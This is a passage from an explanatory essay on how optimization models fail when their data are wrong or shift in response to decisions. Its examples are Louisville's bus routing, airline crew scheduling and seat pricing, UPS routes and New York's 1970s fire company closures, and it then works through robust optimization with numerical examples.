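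Prismatic Services replies that many of the added stops corrected AlphaRoute's own omissions. It says AlphaRoute left out, among others, some 1,500 pupils whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools and nearly all the pupils at two schools. The auditors' estimates for all such corrections add up to 5,018 stops, almost every stop that staff added. That leaves almost none for the new enrolments and parents' requests that Pollio described, so the estimates are probably too high, even if the omissions were real.

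AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told LPM News, part of Louisville's public radio station, that the claim about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He said AlphaRoute had delivered a final plan in May, but the district then asked for another based on new data, which it did not send until mid-June. Emails the station obtained show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on June 13. According to LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, answered that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations.

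Hanlon accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because it also advises districts on routes and start times. Prieto replied that her firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software. But the audit uses one of the firm's clients, Anne Arundel County in Maryland, as an example of a similar district that manages with fewer buses.

The district mostly objected to what Prieto told the school board. Its chief operations officer, Rob Fulk, called her statement that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false" and said staff had already trimmed the routes about as much as they could. But LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* reports that the district accepted 16 of the audit's 17 recommendations.

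The driver shortage would have caused trouble under any formulation. Staff wanted 650 drivers but expected to start the year with about 550. A new school-choice plan, which took effect on the same day, gave many families the option of a school closer to home and let some pupils stay at their old schools. Staff and AlphaRoute had estimated that it would add 100 to 125 routes to the previous year's 731, making at least 831 routes for about 550 drivers. The district had to give each bus more runs or carry fewer pupils, and in April 2024 the board voted to cut transportation to magnet schools. Even with no absences, the 567-bus plan needed more drivers than staff expected to have.

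The district's management decisions made things worse. It cancelled a trial of new start times at a few schools in 2022, then introduced all its changes at once in 2023. It also kept its transportation department, whose staff knew the roads, out of most of the planning. Boston officials, by contrast, had checked and adjusted the optimized routes before using them.

The formulation contributed to the delays mainly through how it treated time. New pupils, missing stops and drivers on unfamiliar roads would have delayed some buses under the old schedule too. Under the new one, a bus made three or four closely linked runs, so a delay on one run could also make it late for the next school. Buses were still late in December, which suggests that the problem was more than first-day confusion, although the district was still short of drivers then. Nobody has rerun the plan with longer boarding times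 and wider margins, so we don't know how many more buses a workable version would have needed.

### Airline crews

Airlines face the same problem with crews. Rosenberger, Schaefer and colleagues (2002), in *A Stochastic Model of Airline Operations*, explain that traditional planning models judge a plan as if every flight took off and landed on schedule. For crews, the basic unit is a pairing, a sequence of flights that one crew works before returning to its home base. If cₚ is the planned cost of pairing p, and xₚ is 1 when the airline uses it and 0 otherwise, the standard problem is to

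- minimize the sum of cₚxₚ over all pairings
- subject to each flight belonging to exactly one chosen pairing.

A long wait between flights usually makes a pairing more expensive, so the solver tends to select tight connections. Suppose a tight connection saves $100 in pay but creates a 5% chance of a disruption that costs $5,000. The planned cost falls by $100, but the expected cost in operation rises by $150, because the risk of disruption adds $250.

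Schaefer and colleagues (2005), in *Airline Crew Scheduling Under Uncertainty*, looked for schedules that would cost less once disruptions were included. One of their methods replaces each pairing's planned cost with an estimate of its cost in operation. The formal problem keeps its structure and remains about as easy to solve, but tight connections now add to the estimated cost. In simulated operations with disruptions, the resulting schedules for three fleets performed better than conventional ones. Some came close to a lower bound on the cost of any schedule, so a more elaborate method could have saved little more in those cases. However, the schedules were compared only in simulation, and estimating costs one pairing at a time misses some of the delays that a late crew causes for other crews.

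### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest's collapse is a less certain example of a schedule with too little slack. After a severe winter storm, the airline cancelled about 16,700 flights in the last 10 days of December 2022, according to Fox Business' *Southwest Airlines reaches $140M settlement with DOT for 2022 holiday debacle*. It kept struggling long after most other airlines had recovered.

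The U.S. Department of Transportation investigated whether Southwest's schedule had been unrealistic, but closed the investigation without a finding as part of a settlement meant to provide quick relief to passengers. The $140 million penalty was for late refunds, poor flight notifications and inadequate customer service. Southwest disputed many of the department's findings and said it had agreed to the order only to settle the matter, as Fortune (2023) reports. The official record therefore doesn't establish that tight scheduling caused the collapse.

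Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports the airline's own explanation, which concerns its recovery from the storm. Andrew Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, said the storm was worse than expected and a wave of late cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver, the software that assigned crews to flights. The software had not recorded changes that had already happened, so it could not reassign the affected crews correctly. On this account, the formal problem had the wrong starting point, and even a perfect solver could have assigned a flight in Denver to a crew that was actually in Chicago.

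Other US airlines used the same software, so its weaknesses can't fully explain why Southwest did so much worse. Southwest later spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including new optimizers for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule after disruptions. In the first nine months of 2025, it ranked third among the 10 largest US carriers for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) attributes the improvement to these investments and waives the last $11 million due to the Treasury. But Southwest had spent more than $1 billion on its operations overall, and the order doesn't separate the effect of the optimizers from that of the other spending.

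### Routes that UPS drivers could use

The delivery company UPS has used route optimization on a much larger scale than Louisville. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), by Holland, Levis and others who worked on the system, describes ORION, which gives each of the company's 55,000 US drivers a route for the day's packages. ORION cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year.

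The shortest route through each day's addresses was not enough. Packages change daily, so the shortest route may visit the same streets in a completely different order from one day to the next. Drivers then lose the benefit of knowing their routes, and regular customers can't predict when a delivery will come. ORION's builders therefore made it keep a desired level of consistency between days. One simple way to express this is to minimize

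miles driven + λ × (changes from the driver's usual order),

where λ is the number of extra miles the company will accept to avoid one change. With λ at zero, a route that saves half a mile by rearranging 30 stops is an improvement. With λ at 0.1, it is worse by 2.5 miles.

UPS also worked hard to persuade drivers and managers to accept the system. It began modernizing its pickup and delivery operations in 2003, so it had years to find out what its model lacked, while Louisville's staff had 23 days. Delays also matter less on delivery routes. Many packages have no exact delivery time, and a van that falls behind in the morning does not leave children at school waiting for its next run.

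## Decisions that change the data they were based on

Some decisions change the quantities the optimizer relied on. A UPS driver's route doesn't change the addresses of the day's packages, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, windmills slow the wind. If an analyst re-estimates the changed quantities and optimizes again, the new decision rests on data that the last one distorted, and collecting more data can make the decisions worse.

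### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different prices. Suppose there is a full fare f₁ and a discount fare f₂, and full-fare passengers tend to book late. The airline sets a protection level s, and stops selling discount tickets once only s seats are left. Protecting one more seat means giving up a certain f₂ for a chance of f₁. If X is the demand for full fares, the best s is therefore roughly the one for which

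P(X ≤ s) = 1 − f₂/f₁.

This is Littlewood's rule. With a half-price discount, the airline should protect as many seats as the median demand for full fares.

The rule assumes that X does not depend on s. But some passengers who would pay the full fare buy a discount ticket if they can, so opening more discount seats lowers full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when an airline ignores this effect and keeps updating its forecast.

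Suppose a flight has 100 seats and fares of $400 and $200. Each time it runs, the same 90 customers try to book in the same order. The first 10 will pay only the discount fare. The next 50 prefer the discount fare but will pay full fare if it is unavailable. The last 30 buy only full-fare tickets. The airline expects full-fare sales to repeat, so it reserves as many seats for full-fare customers as it sold at full fare on the previous flight.

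| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 | $34,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $32,000 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $30,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 7 and later | 30 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |

The airline starts with the best possible plan, because all 10 discount tickets go to people who would not otherwise have flown. But it sees 80 full-fare sales and concludes that it protected 10 seats too many. On the second flight it releases those seats at a discount, 10 flexible customers take them, and full-fare sales fall to 70. The decline ends only when every flexible customer is paying the discount fare. From the seventh flight on, the forecast of 30 full-fare sales is exactly right, so checking the forecast's accuracy would reveal no error. Averaging over all past flights only slows the decline. The protection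 level then takes 83 flights to fall to 40, instead of five.

In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with random demand. The flight has 100 seats, and the discount fare is 70% of the full fare. On average, 50 discount-only customers arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who buy only full fares. The manager wrongly believes that there are 75 discount-only customers, 75 full-fare-only customers and no flexible ones. Using that model, the manager protects 70 seats, but the best number is 95. With the full fare set to 1, the error lowers average revenue only from about 96.5 to 91. Once the manager starts updating the forecast from full-fare sales, however, the protection level drifts down to zero and revenue falls to about 71.

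Kleywegt and colleagues prove limit theorems that give conditions under which protection levels converge, in many cases downwards. A simple updating rule shows what such a condition looks like. After each flight, the manager raises s slightly if recorded full-fare demand exceeded it and lowers s otherwise, with the two steps sized so that the average change is proportional to

(1 − f₂/f₁) − P(X ≤ s).

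Here P(X ≤ s) is the probability for flights that protect s seats. The protection level drifts down wherever P(X ≤ s) is greater than 1 − f₂/f₁. It converges to the point where the two are equal if it drifts down above that point and up below it, and if the steps shrink at a rate that makes their sum infinite and the sum of their squares finite. In the 2004 example, 1 − f₂/f₁ is 0.3, while P(X ≤ s) is more than one half at every s, so the level drifts down to zero.

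That example depends on a second error. The manager counts only tickets sold, not the customers turned away when the plane is full. If the manager counted them too, the same rule would settle at 95, the best level, because the first discount seats go to people who would never pay more. In the $400 example, the airline turns away no full-fare customers, so counting them would not help. Leaving out the effect of discount seats on full-fare demand is enough to cause the spiral.

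Hidden demand can produce a similar spiral in stock control, where a shop that runs out records low sales and then orders less. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates this but calls the result unrealistic, since any inventory manager would correct the forecast by hand. That correction depends on someone noticing the problem, and an empty shelf is easier to notice than a passenger who would have paid twice as much.

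### Stable decisions and best decisions

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this kind of feedback into a general form. Let θ be the decision, such as the settings of a forecasting model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once θ is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss from using θ on data drawn from D. Two different things might then count as a solution:

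- A stable decision θₛ minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ. It is the best response to the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.
- An optimal decision θₒ minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which allows for the way the data change with θ.

If the loss is the negative of revenue, the airline's stable decision is to protect 30 seats and its optimal decision is to protect 90. The airline started at the optimum and moved away from it at the first update. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. It compares the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A leader who anticipates the response can choose the optimum, whereas someone who retrains only reacts to the last round.

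Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If the actual time is 60 − 0.5θ minutes for a forecast of θ, and each actual time becomes the next forecast, then a forecast of 50 is followed by 35, 42.5, 38.75 and so on towards 40, with the error halving each time. If drivers react more strongly and the actual time is 88 − 1.2θ, a forecast of 40 is still stable, in that it produces an actual time of 40. But a forecast of 41 leads to 38.8, then 41.4, then 38.3, and the errors keep growing.

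Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each round, if three conditions hold:

- The loss is smooth, so its gradient changes at a limited rate β.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The data respond weakly enough to the decision. If a unit change in θ moves the distribution by at most ε, then ε must be less than γ/β.

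For the app with squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which separates the two cases above. If any one of the three conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. The airline's revenue consists of straight-line pieces with no curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the process still converges in the $400 example.

Convergence is weak evidence of quality. The app's stable forecast is also its best one (if the spread of travel times doesn't change), but the airline's stable protection level earns $10,000 a flight less than its best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) directly. It gives conditions under which this risk is convex (a convex loss alone is not enough) and algorithms that need fewer trials than general-purpose search. The airline could similarly try several protection levels and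 compare revenue instead of full-fare sales. Another approach is distributionally robust optimization with an ambiguity set that depends on the decision.

### New York's fire companies

Fire protection is harder to experiment with than fares. In January 1968 RAND began working with New York City's Fire Department, where alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 while resources stayed almost constant. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the project, on which Kolesar had worked. The project aimed to protect lives and property, but the team judged most plans by response time. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using such internal measures as proxies for "global ones".

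A fire company is a crew with its engine or ladder truck, and several can share a firehouse. The team found that average travel distance in a region falls with the square root of the number of companies available. In the version that Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, criticize, the response time is

k√(A/(C − U)),

where A is the region's area, C its number of companies, U the number already busy and k a constant that depends on speed. The department compared regions with similar fire hazards and took companies from those with the shortest times. A second model then estimated travel times to each alarm box, to find the company whose removal would lengthen them least.

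Suppose two regions have the same area and hazard class. The busy one has 12 companies, of which three are usually out on calls, and the quiet one has four, all usually free. By the formula, response times in the busy region are two thirds of those in the quiet one, so equalizing them means closing a company in the busy region. If the number of companies out on calls stays the same, this lengthens response times there by 6%, while a closure in the quiet region would lengthen them by 15%. But if the busy region has five times as many alarms, closing a company there adds about 30% more total travel time than closing one in the quiet region. Which closure is better depends on whether the goal is equal response times between regions or the lowest average over all alarms. Green and Kolesar describe a 1976 model by Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, that let managers choose a balance between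 the two.

*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a paper on the project, reports that the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others in November 1972. It also reports savings of over $5 million a year and a fairer distribution of companies. More cuts followed as the city ran out of money. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978 and 10 companies permanently disbanded.

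Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe gives a higher count in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, listing 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977. Those closed in 1974 included second sections, or backup crews at busy firehouses: Engines 41-2 and 50-2 and Ladder 17-2 in the Bronx, Engine 103-2 in Brooklyn, and Engine 91-2 and Ladder 26-2 in Manhattan. Wolfe, apparently a relative of the fire chief John O'Hagan, notes that the Bronx gained 10 companies and lost five over the period. Because her period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, these totals understate the later cuts.

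### What the critics say the models left out

Wallace and Wallace object first to using response time as a proxy, because it was measured only until a company reached the alarm box, and they say that getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes. A uniform delay would not affect which company to close, but they say the delay was longer in crowded, poor neighbourhoods. They also object to averaging over large, mixed regions, which conceals the places and hours with the most fires. Some neighbourhoods had many companies because they had many serious fires, and the models treated the resulting short response times as a sign of surplus.

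Their most serious charge is that the models left out a feedback loop. They argue that by 1968 fires in poor neighbourhoods had become contagious, with damage spreading to surrounding blocks as fires and abandonment emptied buildings. If so, a weaker response to one fire would cause more fires later. The model for choosing individual firehouses used historical alarm frequencies, which could not include fires that a closure would cause later. Unlike the airline's error, this one might have shown up in new data, because more fires keep more companies busy and lengthen the predicted response times. But once a block had burned down, its alarms would fall, and the companies serving it would look unnecessary.

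The two sides also disagree about the data. Wallace and Wallace say the team failed to analyse fire records and timed only 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them engines. Green and Kolesar say the team spent months cleaning five years of alarm records, and that researchers revalidated the travel-time model in other cities. The main objection is about how well travel time represents deaths and damage, and it would remain even if the model predicted travel time perfectly.

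RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) tested that link after most of the cuts, using 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the estimated share of fires that were already serious when a company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile traveled. Since only 3–7% of fires were serious at dispatch, this probably means two or three more serious fires per thousand. The measured effect was therefore small, though in the direction the proxy assumed. But the study looked only at the first company's distance and the fire's state on arrival, so it couldn't detect a shortage of backup crews or later spread to other buildings.

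### How much the closings caused

Joe Flood's book *The Fires* blames the closings for most of the destruction. Its publisher's summary says that the city withdrew fire protection on the basis of RAND's models, and that the resulting fires displaced more than 600,000 people. Wolfe replies that RAND was "not in the room" when the department made its decisions, and that the twelve second sections central to Flood's case were under 4% of all engine and ladder companies. She says five of the twelve were redeployed within their boroughs rather than closed. RAND's own *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that recent changes were "based partially on this analysis". Green and Kolesar call the models influential but acknowledge that some other considerations were openly political.

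The closings can't have started the rise in fires, because alarms had nearly doubled before 1968 and the first cuts came in 1972. They could still have made it worse, but the department closed companies in neighbourhoods that already had many fires, so heavy losses there afterwards are not enough to show that the closings caused them.

The historian Bench Ansfield (2023), in *Born in Flames*, blames the Bronx fires on landlords who burned buildings for insurance payments. After 1968, many states had plans under the federal Fair Access to Insurance Requirements programme (FAIR). These plans covered property that private companies had refused to insure, often for more than the property's market value. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* (2026), a review of Ansfield's later book, reports that the fires largely spared public housing and buildings the city had taken over for unpaid taxes.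 The buildings taken over for taxes are the better comparison, since public housing may have been harder to burn. Fires also declined once arson was no longer profitable.

*The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of FAIR plans across 26 cities. It compares the change after 1968 in neighbourhoods that private insurers had been leaving with the change in other neighbourhoods of the same city, then compares that difference between states that adopted the plans early and states that did not. On average, each affected census tract lost 313 pre-war homes because of the plans, or about 30% of its 1950 housing stock. This is strong evidence for the insurance explanation, but it is an average over many cities and does not measure the effect of the closings in New York.

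Arson and slow response could also both have contributed, because a fire set by a landlord can spread further when a fire company has closed. Wolfe cites a fire chief who estimated in 1977 that 25–40% of building fires were deliberate, which would leave most with other causes. To estimate the effect of the closings, researchers would need to compare blocks that lost a company with blocks that kept theirs and had similar buildings, insurance and fire histories.

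## Robust optimization against a stated set of errors

A feedback loop that nobody has modelled, such as fires that spread because a fire company closed, is hard to allow for. Many parameter errors are easier to handle because the formal problem has the right structure, the decision doesn't change the data, and the analyst can say roughly how far off each number may be. Robust optimization uses these estimates to find the best plan that stays feasible for every error within a stated range.

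The analyst first chooses an uncertainty set U, which contains all the combinations of parameter values that the plan must withstand. If the original linear program minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, its robust counterpart is to

- minimize t
- subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U.

At the solution, t is the highest cost the plan can have anywhere in U, so the solver minimizes a guaranteed cost. In their 2009 book with Laurent El Ghaoui, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski base this definition on three assumptions:

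- The planner must fix every decision before learning the true data.
- The planner can't accept even a small violation of a constraint while the data are in U.
- The planner answers for the consequences only if the true data are in U.

### A choice between two raw materials

The book's first example is a company that makes a drug from an active agent, which it extracts from raw materials. A thousand packs need half a gram of the agent, cost $700 to make and sell for $6,200. Material I costs $100 a kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent per kilogram. Material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. The company can spend $100,000. (The full example has a second drug, which neither plan below makes, and limits on labour, equipment and storage, which neither plan reaches.)

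At these figures, a gram of the agent costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II, so the solver selects only material II, for a predicted profit of $8,820. With material I alone, the predicted profit would be $8,772, or $48 less.

Suppose the agent content of material I may differ from its stated value by up to 0.5%, and that of material II by up to 2%. In the worst case both contents are at their lowest, so the robust counterpart is the same linear program with those values. A gram of agent then costs $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II, so the solver switches to material I.

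| | Nominal plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| Material I bought | 0 kg | 877.7 kg |
| Material II bought | 438.8 kg | 0 kg |
| Packs planned | 17,552 | 17,467 |
| Profit if the stated contents are exact | $8,820 | $8,295 |
| Profit if both materials are as weak as possible | $6,889 | $8,295 |

The worst case for the nominal plan assumes that the company makes fewer packs when it runs short of the agent. The book gives the worst-case profit as $6,929, but its data lead to $6,889. The nominal plan gains $48 on paper but could lose $1,931.

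Almost all of the robust plan's improvement over the nominal plan comes from changing materials rather than from adding a safety margin. If the company stayed with material II and bought enough extra to cover a 2% shortfall, it could guarantee only $6,906.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

When many numbers are uncertain, the result depends on which combinations of errors the set includes. In the constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, suppose each aⱼ may differ from its nominal value āⱼ by at most âⱼ. An error in aⱼ can then raise the left side by at most yⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ|. The robust constraint requires the nominal left side plus a margin to be at most b, and the margin depends on the shape of the set.

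| Set | Errors it includes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Every coefficient may be at its worst at once | y₁ + … + yₙ |
| Ellipsoid | The squares of the errors, each as a fraction of âⱼ, add up to at most Ω² | Ω√(y₁² + … + yₙ²) |
| Budget | At most Γ coefficients are at their worst and the rest are exact | Sum of the Γ largest yⱼ |

A. L. Soyster published the first robust linear program in 1973. It assumes that every coefficient takes its worst value, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call extremely conservative. They prefer ellipsoids, because independent errors partly cancel and their total usually grows like the square root in the table. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Ω²/2), which is 1% when Ω is about 3.03. But if one coefficient accounts for nearly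 all the uncertainty, a plain ellipsoid with that Ω makes the margin larger than necessary, about three times the largest possible error, so they also use a version that combines the ellipsoid with a box.

The square root makes the robust problem nonlinear. Solvers handle this well when the variables are continuous, but it is a serious drawback when some of them must be whole numbers. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, introduced the budgeted set to keep the problem linear. (Dimitris Bertsimas later led the work on Boston's school start times.)

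For a fixed plan, the budgeted margin is the largest possible value of y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ, where each zⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and together they add up to at most Γ. A linear program can't contain a maximization inside a constraint, so Bertsimas and Sim replace it with its dual. Choose a number λ ≥ 0 and, for each coefficient, a number pⱼ ≥ 0 such that λ + pⱼ ≥ yⱼ. Then every allowed choice of z satisfies

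Σ yⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σ pⱼ.

The second inequality holds because the zⱼ add up to at most Γ and none exceeds 1, so the right-hand side is never smaller than the margin. If Γ is a whole number, the right-hand side equals the margin when λ is the Γ-th largest yⱼ and each pⱼ is the amount by which yⱼ exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. For example, if the yⱼ are 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ is 2, the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Setting λ = 3 and p₁ = 2 also gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

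A plan therefore meets the robust constraint exactly when there are values of λ, pⱼ and uⱼ such that

- Σ āⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b
- λ + pⱼ ≥ âⱼuⱼ and −uⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j
- λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The variable uⱼ stands in for |xⱼ|. Everything is linear, and the solver chooses the extra variables along with the plan.

If no more than Γ coefficients change, the plan can't break the constraint. If more change, and the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of a violation is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)). Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound, which is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n. By that bound, these values of Γ keep the chance of a violation below 1%:

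| Uncertain coefficients | Γ needed | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With only five coefficients, all the errors can go the wrong way together one time in 32, so only full protection meets the 1% limit. With 200 coefficients that can each add one unit, a box requires a margin of 200, while the budgeted set requires 34.

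### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim call the loss in the objective "the price of robustness". With errors of 0.1%, it was below 1% for every NETLIB problem, but it rose with larger errors. With errors of up to 2% in PILOT4, the problem whose nominal optimum failed so badly, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%. Even a plan with a violation bound of 50% worsened it by 3.7%. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so there is little cancellation among errors to exploit.

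Bertsimas and Sim also tested a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. They used 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10%, and a weight limit of 4,000. Assuming nominal weights, the best selection was worth 5,592.

| Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value given up |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 0.63% |
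| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 70.7 | 0.00004% | 2.86% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5.5% |

The small losses in value in the middle rows depend on the errors being independent. At Γ = 36.8, the margin is at most about 107 units of weight, or less than 3% of the load. If a faulty scale understated every weight by 3%, the load would exceed the limit, although each error would be well within the 10% allowed. Bertsimas and Sim offer a second formulation for such cases, in which a few common causes drive all the errors and Γ limits how many can be at their worst. To use it, the analyst has to know what the common causes are.

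Full protection can increase risk. Bertsimas and Sim built portfolios from 150 imaginary stocks with independent returns, where stocks with higher expected returns also varied more. With no protection, the solver put everything into the stock with the highest expected return, 20%, and the worst of 10,000 simulations was a loss of 8.9%. At Γ = 20, it spread the money over all 150 stocks, which lowered the expected return to 16.8% but raised the worst result to a gain of 12.5%. At Γ = 45, it put everything into one low-risk stock, because diversification doesn't improve the guaranteed return when enough stocks can do badly at once. The expected return fell to 15.0%, the worst result barely changed, at 12.7%, and the standard deviation nearly doubled.

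Robustness reduces performance much more for the antenna with 40 rings. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare the fragile nominal design with two designs they made robust to errors of 0.1%. Each range comes from 100 random trials.

| Design | Unwanted response with exact weights | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
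| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The ellipsoidal design's calculated response is 3.6 times worse than the nominal design's 0.018, but most of that difference is not a real loss of performance, because nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018. Both robust designs also withstood random errors 20 times as large as those in their sets, which the theory does not guarantee. The only exception was a deviation of at most 0.009 in the ellipsoidal design's main beam.

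### Is the worst case too cautious?

One objection to planning for the worst case is that it wastes resources on events that almost never happen. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski reply that some constraints can't be violated at all. A bridge must not become unstable under a slightly different load, and a chemical plant can't use more of an intermediate product than its earlier stages have made. Their reply is weaker for constraints that can be relaxed by spending money, since a company that runs short of a material can often buy more.

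They also prove that the method is often no more pessimistic than the stated set of errors requires. If each constraint has its own uncertain numbers, unconnected to those in other constraints, and the feasible plans are bounded, the guaranteed value equals the best value achievable in the worst single case. In the drug example, $8,295 is also the most the company could earn if it knew beforehand that both materials would be as weak as possible.

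The result can fail when constraints share their errors. Suppose a planner must divide one unit between x₁ and x₂, both at least zero, so that a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The coefficient a₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a₂ is always 2 − a₁. If the planner knows a₁, putting everything into x₁ satisfies both constraints when a₁ is at least 1, and putting everything into x₂ satisfies them otherwise. But no single division works for both a₁ = 0.5 and a₁ = 1.5, so the robust counterpart has no solution.

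The planner in this example needs to wait for the data, which the first assumption of the basic method rules out. Adjustable robust optimization drops that assumption for some decisions. Suppose the goal is to minimize x₁ subject to x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂, where ζ can be anything from 0 to 0.9. If the planner must fix both variables in advance, x₂ has to satisfy the first constraint at ζ = 0.9 and the second at ζ = 0, and the lowest possible x₁ is 20. If the planner can choose x₂ after seeing ζ, the lowest possible x₁ falls to about 2.41.

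However, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that adjustable decisions can't improve the guaranteed value under the conditions of the earlier theorem, where each constraint has separate errors and plans are bounded. This holds even if the decisions depend on all the data. In the drug example, measuring the materials before deciding how much to buy would not raise the guarantee above $8,295, though it could raise the profit in ordinary years.

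A plan with adjustable decisions is a set of rules, such as how much stock to order after each possible history of demand. Searching over all such rules is usually impossible, so people often consider only rules in which each order is a constant plus a weighted sum of past demands. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested these simple rules on 768 randomly generated stock-control problems with 10 periods and demand uncertain by 10% to 50%. The simple rules had the same worst-case cost as the best possible rules in every problem. Orders fixed in advance had at least twice that worst-case cost in about 40% of the problems, counting the 15% in which no fixed plan was feasible, and matched it in another 38%. More complicated rules often had a much lower average cost than the simple ones.

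Much of the excess caution therefore comes from treating decisions as final when they can be changed later. A district that can send a spare bus after a breakdown doesn't need to plan as if no other bus could help with a delayed route.

### Errors outside the set

Under the third assumption, the guarantee covers only data in U. Leaving more slack than U requires does not improve the solver's objective. In the drug example, the robust plan uses all of the agent if material I is 0.5% weak. If it is 1% weak, the company falls short and its profit drops to $7,812.

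The robust solution also depends on the stated sizes of the errors. The solver switched to material I because its stated error was 0.5%, and it would have done the same for any figure below about 1.95%. If material I really varies by 2%, the robust plan's profit can fall to $6,846, slightly below the nominal plan's worst case. With many suppliers to choose from, the solver would tend to pick those whose variability had been understated, which is the optimizer's curse applied to error ranges instead of estimates.

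A robust design can still perform much worse when the set leaves out a whole type of error, as a second antenna from the 2009 book shows. The antenna has 16 transmitters in a row and should send its energy into a narrow cone. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski made one design robust to errors of 1% in the transmitters' positions, and it put 84% of the energy into the cone. When they added errors of up to 3% in the strength and timing of the signals, which the set did not include, the share fell to 46% on average.

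The proposed remedy is the globalized robust counterpart. The plan must still satisfy each constraint for every error in the stated set U. For an error outside U, it may violate the constraint by at most α times the error's distance from U, where the planner chooses α. An antenna designed this way put only 70% of its energy into the cone under ideal conditions, but still put 66% there with both kinds of error. The designers had to know that signal errors were possible before they could limit the antenna's sensitivity to them.

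Some errors fall outside any such set. A 5% margin around the zero in Dantzig's vinegar entry is still zero, and his formal problem had no salt limit to put a margin around. In Louisville, a range of 30 to 60 seconds per stop would have covered the disagreement about boarding times, but no range around an existing number could have accounted for the 5,000 stops that staff added in July.

Once somebody thinks of a missing factor, adding it to the set can leave the design performing almost as well under the original conditions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned the truss that had yielded under a stray load, using a set that contained the main load and every stray load up to a tenth as large at the joints the first design had used. Under the main load, the new truss yielded only 0.24% more than the original. In the worst case within the set, the original yielded more than 3,360 times as much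 as it did under the main load alone, while the new truss yielded 1.003 times that main-load amount.

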